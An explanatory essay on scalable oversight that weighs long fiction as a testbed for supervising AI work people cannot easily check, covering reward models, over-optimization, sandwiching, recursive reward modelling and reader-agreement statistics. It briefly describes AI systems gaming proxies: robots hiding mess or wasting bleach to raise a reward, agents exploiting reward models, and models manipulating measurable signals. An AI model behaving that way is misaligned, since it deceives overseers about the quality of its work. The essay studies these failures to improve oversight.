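# Long-form creative writing as a testbed for scalable oversight

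## Supervising work that is too long or too hard to check

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems when people cannot check the work well enough, or quickly enough, without help. Examples of such work include a research report with two hundred references and a week of actions by an AI system with access to tools. Experiments on this kind of work are difficult because finding out whether the supervision succeeded takes so much time and effort. Researchers therefore look for testbeds, which are tasks they can study now that share the difficult features of a later task they cannot yet study directly. Long fiction is one candidate, since a fantasy novel takes hours to read and readers disagree about how good it is.

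### Training on human preferences

The difficulty begins with how developers train language models. After its first round of training, a model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard remedy, which has three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good responses. They then collect preference data by having people pick the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and they train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model can then give any new text a single score. In the last step, the first model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the first model more likely to produce high-scoring text. No person needs to read anything during this last step, which makes the method affordable.

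The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives text A the score *a* and text B the score *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring option a 73 per cent probability, and a lead of three points gives it 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

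Preference training is now one of several stages. For mathematics and other fields where a program can check the answer, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't need a person to judge each response. Lambert writes that developers still rely on preferences for qualities that are hard to quantify, and his main example is style.

### Over-optimization

A reward model stands in for the people whose choices it learned from, but its scores match their judgments only up to a point. Suppose readers comparing short stories tend to pick the ones with a few fresh similes, and the reward model learns this association. The writing model starts out using almost no similes. As training brings it to two or three a page, the reward model's score rises from 4 to 6, and readers like the new stories better too. With further training, the stories reach fifteen similes a page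 and a score of 9, but readers now like them less than the ones they saw at the start. Over-optimization is the stage of training at which the proxy score still rises while the quality it stood for falls. Here it began somewhere between three and fifteen similes a page, but the score doesn't show where, so someone would have to go back and read the stories to find out.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates it with a cleaning robot. The amount of bleach the robot uses normally correlates with how well it cleans, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

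Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human verdicts in the quantity they needed would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model play the part of the people, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimized against the small ones. The large model's score (the "gold" score) first rose and then fell. One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling: generate *n* responses and keep the one the proxy scores highest. There the gold score followed

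R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are fitted constants. The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. Setting the slope, α − 2βd, to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the entire gain has gone.

More preference data moves the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimization brings no reliable gain and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the maximum gain by about 41 per cent. Both studies used another model's score as the "true" quality, so their results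 describe how a proxy diverges from its teacher model. They don't measure how far the teacher model's scores were from human readers' judgments.

Reward models also seem to need a minimum number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues saw very little improvement over chance in reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000. Collecting that many is manageable for paragraph-length answers. But if each output took eight hours to read, one comparison would take sixteen hours, and 2,000 would take 32,000 hours, or about sixteen years of full-time work for one person. The threshold comes from older models and short texts, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it gives an idea of how much preference training depends on quick judgments.

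### Lack of time and lack of skill

Verdicts can be out of reach for two reasons, and the literature has tended to run them together under one name.

Amodei and colleagues assumed an evaluator who is fully competent but short of time. Ideally, their office-cleaning robot would maximize the user's satisfaction after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training attempt, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under a rug does well on that check. They suggested revealing the real reward on a small fraction of attempts and using those to learn which quick checks can be trusted and when.

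By 2022 the emphasis had moved to work that is too hard to check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. An evaluator could spend a month on such a system's output and still miss a mistake.

A crude way to distinguish work that is too long to check from work that is too hard is to imagine giving the evaluator unlimited time. If the verdicts become reliable, the evaluator only lacked time. The two problems call for different help. A busy expert may only need a pointer to the right page, since she will recognize the fault once she sees it. Someone without the expertise can study the same page and still miss the fault, so she needs an explanation she can test. Real tasks often combine both problems. Zhou, Xi and colleagues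 (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* that people who commission software from a model lack the knowledge to specify it well, and often the time and patience.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm human checking long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. It cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. It also finds more code and fewer review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects, though comments per line are a rough measure of attention because a reviewer can read closely without commenting. The argument still gives a reason to take seriously experiments in which the evaluator is competent but short of time, even though they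 leave out the more alarming problem of output that experts cannot understand.

Most proposed remedies assist the evaluator. Decomposition splits one hard judgment into smaller ones that are easier to check, and critiques give the evaluator a written account of a text's faults. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. There is little evidence that these methods work on open-ended tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the case for debate as mainly theoretical. It adds that step-by-step supervision has done best in mathematics, where individual steps can be verified, and that open-ended agent work often lacks verifiable labels for each step. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly finds it unclear whether the proposals work on loosely specified research tasks. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier developer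 using such protocols in production.

### Sandwiching

Methods for supervising work that people cannot check seem hard to test, because the test requires someone who can tell whether the method worked. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposes a way around this. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, so that its ability is sandwiched between theirs, and then try to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot program supervise a model that writes short functions, and the goal is to match a model trained on feedback from software engineers. In another, people who speak only English or only French supervise a model that translates between the two languages.

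Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a protocol in which the non-experts supervise the model. They may question it and use whatever tools they like, but they get no help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. They keep trying until they are convinced that the model performs the task reliably. The experts then compare the result with what a model achieves under their own careful supervision. If the result falls short, the researchers revise the method and begin again. The eventual aim is a method that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt, with no expert to catch their errors. The non-experts therefore need to be right and to have good reason to believe it.

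The accompanying experiment was small but covered both kinds of shortage, knowledge and time. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions up to professional level, where the participants lacked the knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of comprehension questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Any educated adult can answer those after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, but the participants had only five. (A commenter on Cotra's post had suggested creating non-experts this way, by giving capable people too little time.) Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model that was often wrong.

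| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU (lack of skill) | Timed QuALITY (lack of time) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four assisted participants, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Expert level, from earlier publications | 90.0 | 93.5 |

One way to express such a result is performance gap recovered, the share of the gap between a weak baseline and the best attainable result that a method closes. With unaided participants as the baseline, individuals who chatted with the model recovered 55 per cent of the gap on MMLU and 63 per cent on timed QuALITY, which is a lot for such a simple method.

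The conditions were favourable, though. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Someone supervising work beyond human ability would not have that feedback. The results also exclude one participant per task who did far better than the rest unaided, which left four people on each task. When the weighted vote on an MMLU question reached its maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right only 81 per cent of the time, so the method failed the requirement that non-experts know when they are right.

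In the QuALITY task, participants did well by asking the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then checking that the quotation was in the story. But one participant reported that on questions of interpretation, such as the story's message, the model tended to invent things or rely on very weak hints in the text.

Later work has kept the sandwiching design but replaced some of the people with language models. Zhou and colleagues had non-experts specify a website by answering a long series of small questions, and scored the resulting document against a hidden statement of what the user wanted. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, the share of requirements met rose from 0.36 under ordinary conversation to 0.55. These main figures come from tests in which a language model played the user and a judge model replaced the expert. A judge model is a language model asked to score, rank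 or review a text, and this one worked from a rubric, a written list of criteria. The team also ran smaller checks with human users and human judges.

### Ground truth and agreement

All of these experiments need ground truth, which is a reference answer, independent of the evaluator, for scoring a judgment right or wrong. MMLU has an answer key, and a game of Go has a winner and a loser. Cotra sets Go aside as a case study because its signal is exact and readily available. She is interested in what she calls fuzzy tasks, such as story-writing, for which nobody can write down an adequate signal. Gao and colleagues stipulated that one model's score was the ground truth.

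A sandwiching experiment on a fuzzy task has to use the experts' verdict as its reference, which works only to the extent that the experts agree. If a second expert would have reversed the first one's verdict, a non-expert who disagrees with the first hasn't clearly made a mistake. So it makes sense to measure expert agreement first.

Raw percentages mislead here, because people agree by accident. Suppose two readers each choose the better story in 100 pairs, and they make the same choice in 54. If each favours the first story about half the time, chance alone would produce 50 matches. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

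κ = (0.54 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.04 / 0.50 = 0.08.

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so these readers barely agree. Even that small agreement may be luck, since two people tossing coins would match on 54 or more pairs out of 100 about one time in four. Correcting for chance matters more when choices are lopsided. If two readers each pick the first story 90 per cent of the time, they will match on 82 per cent of pairs by chance, so 84 per cent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.11.

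A low kappa can result from careless readers or from readers with consistent but different tastes, and there is no way to tell which from kappa alone. Either way, it limits what a reward model can do, because a model that predicted the first reader's choices perfectly would match the second reader's on 54 pairs out of 100.

When evaluators rank several texts instead of choosing between two, the usual measure of agreement is a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of all possible pairs of texts that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. If two rankings of four stories agree on five of the six pairs, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

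## The argument for practising on fiction

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses writing a fantasy novel as one of two examples to explain how people might train AI systems on work they cannot easily judge. An agent writes the novel, and someone has to read all of it before the agent can receive even one score. The paper proposes giving this reader another AI agent as an assistant, to summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The reader then scores the novel with the help of these reports.

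Leike and colleagues' other example is the academic researcher task. An agent runs a series of experiments and writes a paper, and the assistant reviews whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper is clear, interesting, novel and faithful to the results. The pairing suggests that people could learn something about supervising research by supervising novels, but they don't make that argument. They use both examples to explain a method called recursive reward modelling.

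### Recursive reward modelling

The method trains a series of agents, starting with A₁ on a task that a person can judge unaided. For a novel, A₁ might learn to summarize single chapters. The person compares its summaries with the chapters, a reward model learns from the person's judgments, and A₁ trains against the reward model. A₂ might then learn to trace one character through the whole book, while the person checks its account against A₁'s chapter summaries instead of rereading everything. A₃ writes the novel, and the person judges it with A₂'s help. In general, agent A₍ₖ₋₁₎ helps the person evaluate agent Aₖ, and the person does a smaller share of the evaluation at each step.

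Leike and colleagues base the method on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn people's intentions from their feedback accurately enough that nobody has to write those intentions down as a formal rule. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, where "easier" may mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights.

They support the assumption about evaluation with an analogy from computer science. With known algorithms, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time, but anyone can check a proposed trip quickly. They concede that this advantage disappears for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer may be as hard as working it out, but they think it returns if the person also asks for an explanation.

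By the same analogy, ordinary reward modelling resembles a logical statement of the form ∃x φ(x), meaning that there is a novel *x* that the person, on reading it, finds good. Adding an assistant changes the statement to ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). If *y* is a complaint about the novel, for instance, the statement means that some novel survives every complaint. The person then weighs one complaint at a time, which is much less work than reading the book, but the verdict is only as good as the assistant's ability to find the most serious complaint.

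The person also has to split the evaluation into parts that cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that if the evaluation neglects some aspect of the outcome, the new agent might optimize that aspect in an arbitrary direction. If the assistant reports only on plot, grammar, character and prose, a novel with a stolen plot can score as well as an original one, and if copying makes the characters more consistent, training will favour copying. Leike and colleagues include novelty in their checks for the research paper but don't name it in their list for the novel, which ends in "and so on". They suggest that one agent propose the split and another look for omissions, which works as long as the second agent can think of what is missing.

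I find one other step less secure than it looks.

Leike and colleagues call the assistant's tasks strictly simpler than writing a novel, because each covers one aspect and requires much less text. A report on a character may be short, but both the assistant writing it and anyone checking it have to read the whole book.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, avoided this by splitting up the text. Their model, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, summarized short passages of a book, then summarized the summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People judged each summary only against the text it was made from. A little over 5 per cent of the best model's book summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average its summaries were much worse than human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than those from any individual step,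 because errors accumulated from one step to the next.

### What direct feedback would cost

A reader who manages 250 words a minute needs six hours for a novel of 90,000 words and twelve hours to compare two. Ten thousand comparisons take 120,000 hours, or about sixty working years of 2,000 hours each. In general, *N* comparisons of texts of *L* words, at *r* words a minute, take

2NL / 60r hours.

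The assumed speed is reasonable. Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults silently read English fiction at 260 words a minute. People who read for a purpose may be much slower. Wu and colleagues paid people to read and summarize whole books, and the reading alone took more than twelve hours on average. At that pace, the 10,000 comparisons would take 120 years.

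Someone who reads five novels and ranks them produces ten pairs from thirty hours of reading, which cuts the sixty years to fifteen. But pairs from one ranking overlap, so they contain less information than ten separate comparisons. An assistant could save more time if it condensed each novel into a reliable 5,000-word report. A comparison would then take forty minutes, and the whole job a little over three years.

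The number of comparisons is the least certain part of the calculation. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, raises the possibility that larger models learn more from each verdict, in which case developers might do best to collect far fewer verdicts and spend much more on each. One person could make a hundred comparisons of novels in thirty weeks, which is feasible. But some of the reading has to continue as the writing model changes. Leike and colleagues point to early experiments in which agents learned to exploit reward models that no longer received new feedback.

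### The premises

Shlegeris also argues more generally that scalable oversight mainly addresses a lack of time, so researchers should imagine that they can judge a few outputs with difficulty, rather than none at all. Long fiction fits this description because an experimenter can read three of the novels and find out whether the supervision worked.

The full argument for fiction as a testbed needs six claims:

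- Novels are expensive to judge, so a method that saves evaluators' time has something to save.
- Any literate adult can understand a single page, so the experiment isolates lack of time from lack of knowledge.
- The parts of a novel depend on one another over long distances, as the parts of a research project do.
- A failed novel does little harm.
- Material is plentiful.
- Experts are available to check the results.

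Novels do take a long time to judge, but much of the experimental work uses short pieces. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a model to write stories of 1,000 words. Reading one takes four minutes, and a single person could get through 10,000 comparisons in eight months. Researchers can use stories of that length to test whether a reward model learns someone's taste, but scalable oversight would save little reading time on them. For novels, six hours may even be too low an estimate of the time needed to judge one, since readers sometimes change their minds about a book years later.

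A page of a novel is easier to understand than a page of machine code, which Leike and colleagues mention as an example of work too technical for most people to evaluate, but it can still be hard to judge. The blog post *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?* describes its author's difficulty in judging a sample of metafiction from an OpenAI model, a genre the author rarely reads and generally dislikes. Comprehension can also fail without context. Wu and colleagues' model, which had only one passage of *Pride and Prejudice* and earlier summaries, mistook a request for the main character's hand for a dance for a marriage proposal. So fiction separates lack of time from lack of skill fairly well when the evaluator checks the story for factual errors, but less well when the evaluator judges its quality.

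The long-distance connections are the strongest reason to prefer a novel to a collection of short stories. A 300-page book has 44,850 pairs of pages, and a contradiction can lie between any two of them. Wu and colleagues mention mysteries, where an early detail turns out to matter only later, and novels in which love or resentment builds up through hints too small for any chapter summary. They chose fiction because they expected it to be the hardest kind of book to summarize. Their results fit that expectation, though the sample is small. Only six of the forty books in their final test were non-fiction, and all six were among the eleven whose summaries scored highest. Some novels are a series of loosely connected episodes, but where the connections are dense, they may make any method that splits the evaluation into parts fail, and a testbed is useful for finding such failures.

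Leike and colleagues observe that an agent choosing music has fewer opportunities to cause damage than one cleaning a room. Writing a novel is closer to choosing music. Experimenters can let a model over-optimize and study the bad novels that result, which would be reckless with an agent that controlled a company's servers. But the test then leaves out rare disasters. One terrible chapter makes a novel somewhat worse, while one deleted database can outweigh a month of good work. Tests on fiction will therefore overstate the value of a method that only raises average quality.

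Plenty of human writing exists, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a way to get training data from expert examples without asking anyone to judge them. The method splits a piece of expert writing into an opening and a continuation, has a model write a rival continuation, and counts the human one as better. This assumes the expert's continuation is always better. Another problem is that models may already know famous books. When Wu and colleagues changed many of the names in a Harry Potter book, their model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. They ran their final test on books published in 2020, after the model's training data ended, and testing a newer model requires newer books. AI-written novels avoid this problem and cost little to produce, but they come without readers' verdicts.

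There are many editors, critics and teachers of writing, but not all of them are neutral. The same blog post points out that many writers would strongly prefer not to be automated, while people who work with language models have reasons to want the models to do well. Hiding each text's authorship helps if the experts can't guess it. A sandwiching experiment would also depend on how much the experts agree with one another.

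### Is a novel easier to judge than to write?

Recursive reward modelling needs evaluation to be easier than production, which may not hold for novels. A person can check a round trip through a network by following it once, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a novel is good. Seeing why the middle of a book drags may take most of the insight needed to fix it, in which case the evaluator has to be nearly as skilled as the author.

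In terms of labour, the assumption looks safe. A person can read in six hours what took another person months to write, and many readers who could never write a novel can tell, to some extent, a good one from a bad one. The assumption concerns what is easier for the person supervising, so a language model's ability to produce a novel faster than anyone can read it doesn't count against it.

Training can also rely on relative judgments. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports sampling its judge model seven times as often as usual when comparing pieces of creative writing. Repeated sampling averages out random variation, but it can't remove disagreement caused by ambiguity about which piece is better. The paper still treats the resulting win rates as robust indicators of relative quality. They are robust in the sense that the verdicts are stable, but stable verdicts can still be wrong.

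The answer probably differs between faults and merits. Two quoted passages are enough to prove a contradiction, however long it took to find them, so an assistant can do the searching and a person can check the result. No pair of passages can prove in the same way that a novel is moving. Even proving that a novel contains no contradictions would require ruling out every possible pair. The assumption therefore looks strong for an assistant that finds faults and much weaker for one that vouches for quality.

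### Does it mainly make models more capable?

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* presents the broader objection that developers should train AI systems only for simpler behaviours that people feel competent to judge without AI help, and should build agreement against anything more ambitious, such as an AI chief executive. On this view, a technique for training models on work that people can't judge looks mostly like capabilities research, which makes models more powerful without making them safer. Applied to fiction, the objection is that the experiment will mainly produce a model that writes better novels.

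One commenter replied that the danger comes much more from a model's competence than from training it to do complicated jobs. If developers keep building more capable models but can only train them on signals they can measure from outside, they invite the models to manipulate those signals. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives a more specific reason to want such training: AI agents that do alignment research would have to perform hard-to-supervise, fuzzy tasks reliably. Another commenter agreed with the objection, arguing that companies will have strong incentives to find these techniques anyway, so safety researchers could leave the work to them.

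Creative writing gives that last argument some support, since OpenAI had already trained a model for it and its chief executive had published a sample. A safety researcher is therefore unlikely to add much to the field's ability to generate stories. But the experiment may also add little to safety if its only finding is that the stories got better. An experiment that measures how often assisted readers miss a planted error is easier to defend, because we learn something about the supervision whether or not the novels improve.

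The main worry in the post, however, is that arguments for scalable oversight can be circular. They conclude that a new system is safe because the assistant that helped evaluate it was safe, but nobody has yet built a safe assistant. Leike and colleagues compare their reasoning to mathematical induction, which needs a first case as well as a valid step from each case to the next. Fiction is useful because a person can read the book and check the assistant's report. This establishes the first case for reports on novels, but it doesn't carry over to an assistant that reviews research nobody can follow.

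### Who has used fiction this way

The clearest example of practising on fiction is the book-summarizing model trained by Wu and colleagues. OpenAI says in its announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), that it trained the model to test scalable alignment techniques, and describes the result as the first large-scale empirical work on scaling them. Bowman and colleagues used short stories with comprehension questions and a time limit. Ye and Benton trained one model on stories and another on plans for alignment research, with a stronger language model in place of an expert. None of the three studies used the task Leike and colleagues described in 2018, in which a model writes a whole novel and people judge it with an assistant's help.

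Others have used fiction for different purposes, or explained the same method without it. *LitBench* (2025), a collection of paired stories from a Reddit forum, addresses the lack of ground truth because this lack hinders progress in creative writing itself. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) explains recursive reward modelling with traffic planning, where auxiliary agents check, for example, whether a road's width meets safety standards. Leike's talk slides, *Scalable agent alignment* (2019), illustrate the assistant's work with checks on whether a research paper is novel and well written, and whether its experiments and proofs are correct.

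*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, studies research judgment directly by testing whether models can identify which of several AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. This makes fiction less necessary as a stand-in for judging proposals. However, the benchmark has only 92 comparisons, and because a proposal is a plan, judging one doesn't require checking months of finished work.

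## Agreement studies: how far readers concur about stories and novels

Published figures for agreement about fiction run from slightly below zero to 0.99. Readers and texts differ a great deal, but much of the spread arises because the figures measure two different things. Some measure how closely one reader's ratings match another's, and others measure how stable the average rating of a whole panel is. A panel's average can be very stable even when any two of its members barely agree.

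### Single readers and panels

The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two kinds of figure. Let ρ be the reliability of a single reader, which is roughly the correlation between two readers' ratings of the same stories. The average of *n* readers then has the reliability

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.1, the average ratings from two groups of twenty readers rating the same stories would correlate at about 2 / 2.9 = 0.69. Reaching 0.9 would take 81 readers per group. For a novel that takes six hours to read, one score would then require 486 hours of reading.

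The calculation holds if the readers come from one population, rate independently and are about equally reliable. It also treats everything the readers share, including their biases, as signal. If they all mark a book down because of its cover, their average rating will be reliable but too low.

The formula can also be inverted to compare studies with panels of different sizes. If the average of a panel of *n* readers has reliability *R*, the implied reliability of a single reader is R / (n − (n − 1)R).

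### Concrete traits

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduced HANNA, a collection of 1,056 stories. For each of 96 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, it has one story by a person and ten by language models of the time. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, scored each story from 1 to 5 for relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity, but not for overall quality. The reliability of the three workers' average score ranged from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity, which is equivalent to between 0.11 and 0.30 for a single worker. For example, one human-written story received a 5, a 2 and a 4 for relevance.

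Reliability was 0.29 for coherence and 0.46 for engagement, although coherence seems like something people should agree on. The confidence interval for coherence runs from 0.10 to 0.48, so the order of the two could easily be due to chance.

Careless workers may be an obvious cause of low agreement. Chhun and colleagues rejected ratings made in under 30 seconds and asked for the name of the first character, but someone can pass both checks without reading closely. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) investigated this problem in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, using 200 human-written story fragments of up to 150 words. They ran the same task on three days with new workers each time, then gave it to three English teachers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but also handles larger groups and graded scales.

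| Krippendorff's alpha, human-written fragments | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, day 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Crowd workers, day 2 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Crowd workers, day 3 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| English teachers | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.01 |

Many workers were careless. Excluding workers whose median time was below 40 seconds removed 42 per cent of the ratings on average, and one worker's median was 13 seconds. But the teachers, who spent about 70 seconds on each fragment, agreed with one another no more than the workers did on their better days.

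Two of the teachers later met to re-rate the stories on which they had disagreed most, leaving out likability. In about a fifth of cases, one of them changed their earlier score. After discussion they reached consensus on 80 per cent of the stories, so some of the original disagreement was probably error. But they may also have settled on some scores to be agreeable, so I wouldn't treat the 80 per cent as the share of disagreement that was error.

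Agreement also depends on the texts being rated. When the same teachers rated fragments by GPT-2, an early language model, their agreement on relevance rose from 0.25 to 0.54. Many of those fragments strayed from the prompt, which is easy to notice. Agreement on grammar fell to 0.00, although all three teachers gave the same score to about a quarter of the fragments. Nearly all the fragments were grammatical, so there were few differences for the teachers to agree on.

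Readers can agree somewhat more on questions about a story's structure. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) had three annotators rate whether stories were logical, rationally connected and complete, and how strongly they read as narratives. The reliability of the three annotators' average ratings ranged from 0.36 to 0.67, and that of a single annotator's ratings ranged from 0.16 to 0.40. The annotators still disagreed about basic matters, such as whether a story opens in a settled or a disrupted situation.

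People also agree about some traits that sound subjective. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether one language model could convey a concept to another through labelled examples. "Comic voice" was among the concepts that models seemed likely to remain unable to convey. People had moderate to high agreement on 76 per cent of the concepts that the models struggled to convey, although these concepts came from eight domains, not only fiction.

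### The worth of a short story

A more optimistic tradition in psychology began with Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique in 1982. Experts in a field independently rate a set of works without being given a definition of creativity. If they agree enough, their average rating is used as the measure of creativity. Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, trace the method to Amabile's claim that experts largely share a tacit understanding of what is creative in their field.

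Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013), in *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, applied it to 205 short stories by college students, each titled either "Execution" or "2305". Ten professional writers scored the stories for creativity from 1 to 10, and the reliability of their average score was 0.93. This implies a reliability of about 0.57 for a single writer, far higher than any in the crowd-worker studies.

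A group of 106 college students rated the same stories. Random sets of ten students had an average reliability of 0.53, which implies only 0.10 for a single student. The article reports the whole group's reliability as 0.93 in its introduction and 0.99 in its results. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.92, so the lower figure is more plausible. Either figure would be high because of the number of raters, even though individual students agreed little with one another.

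The writers' agreement may overstate how well experts agree in general. Ordinary students wrote the stories, so the quality probably varied widely, and raters were told to compare the stories with one another and use the full scale. The technique also has a selection effect, since researchers set aside panels that fail to agree. Kaufman and colleagues mention a study by Hickey (2001) in which three composers disagreed about children's music, which made their ratings unusable.

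Agreement was far lower in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). Seven undergraduates in English and psychology compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories without knowing which model had written each one. Two readers preferred the same story 51.9 per cent of the time, and alpha was 0.04. On the five individual traits, alpha ranged from 0.02 for narrative complexity to 0.19 for empathy, so judging traits separately raised agreement on only some of them.

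Harel-Canada and colleagues used the same traits in 2024 and found a reliability of 0.60 for averaged ratings. In the new study, averaging five readers' ratings gave a reliability of only 0.27. The older collection mixed human stories with stories from some weak models, whereas each pair in the new study came from two strong models by the same developer, such as GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Agreement may therefore fall as models improve, even if readers stay just as careful.

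The paper attributes the disagreement to taste. For six of the seven readers, the overall choice closely followed at least one trait (kappa 0.47 to 0.83), and the readers gave the traits different weights. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who picked a story at random and then chose it for all six questions would appear perfectly consistent. The fastest reader's median time was under two minutes for two stories and six answers. The paper also cites three pairs on which all seven readers agreed, but seven people choosing at random would all agree on about one pair in sixty. Showing readers some of the pairs again a few weeks later would have been a better test.

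Readers sometimes agree more than this on pairwise comparisons. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, three annotators choosing the better story overall reached a kappa of 0.55, and any two of them agreed on 77 to 85 per cent of pairs. The comparison involved a baseline system, so the differences in quality may have been larger.

Overall judgments thus produced some of the highest and some of the lowest agreement figures. Readers agree more on concrete traits than on overall quality when a fault is obvious, as with GPT-2's irrelevant fragments, but they have little to agree about when the stories hardly differ on a trait.

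### Whole novels

The largest body of evidence on novels comes from The Riddle of Literary Quality, a Dutch project that surveyed almost 14,000 readers in 2013. Readers picked novels from a list of 401 recent ones and scored each pick from 1 to 7, once for how good it was and once for how literary. *Literary quality in the eye of the Dutch reader* (Koolen, van Dalen-Oskam and colleagues, 2020) reports more agreement about which novels were literary than the researchers had expected.

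Agreement on how literary a novel is isn't quite the same as agreement on how good it is, because "literary" is partly the name of a category, and readers can place a book in it without enjoying it. The respondents also saw the author and title and rated the books from memory, so they could draw on reviews, prizes and where shops had shelved the book. Some explained a low score only by saying that the book was a suspense novel. Literary novels by women scored about half a point lower, on average, than those by men.

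To reduce these influences, van Cranenburgh and Koolen (2020), in *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test*, gave 48 readers anonymous 250-word passages from eight of the novels. A literary novel that had ranked 7th in the survey came sixth of the eight, while a thriller that had ranked 156th came third. Most readers' rankings still correlated moderately to strongly with the survey, so the text itself had some effect on the ratings. But each passage was an arbitrary sample of its book, and readers who saw only one page couldn't consider the plot.

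The passages' average scores ranged from 3.4 to 5.8, and individual readers' scores typically differed from a passage's average by about 1.5 points. These figures imply a single-reader reliability of roughly 0.18. Eight passages are too few for a precise estimate, but the value is consistent with van Cranenburgh and Koolen's statement that 50 to 100 ratings are enough for a reliable average.

In their explanations, several readers picked out the same phrase, in which a woman thinks of herself as "Mrs Pacman", but they disagreed about whether it was any good. One gave it as the reason for a 6 and another as the reason for a 1.

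None of these experiments had a panel read the same complete novels without knowing who wrote them. An estimate for novels therefore has to rely on either the Riddle survey of whole books, which wasn't blind, or the blind follow-up, which didn't cover whole books.

### The accuracy ceiling

A simple model shows how far low agreement limits a judge, human or machine. Suppose that for each pair of stories there is a majority taste, and that each reader follows it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two readers make the same choice if both follow the majority or both depart from it, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². If each position in the pair is equally likely to hold the favourite, chance agreement is one half, and so

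κ = (q² + (1 − q)² − ½) / ½ = (2q − 1)².

A perfect judge always chooses the majority's favourite, so it matches a given reader with probability q = (1 + √κ) / 2. That is 66 per cent for a kappa of 0.1 and 82 per cent for 0.4. The seven undergraduates had a kappa of 0.04, so a perfect judge would match one of them 60 per cent of the time.

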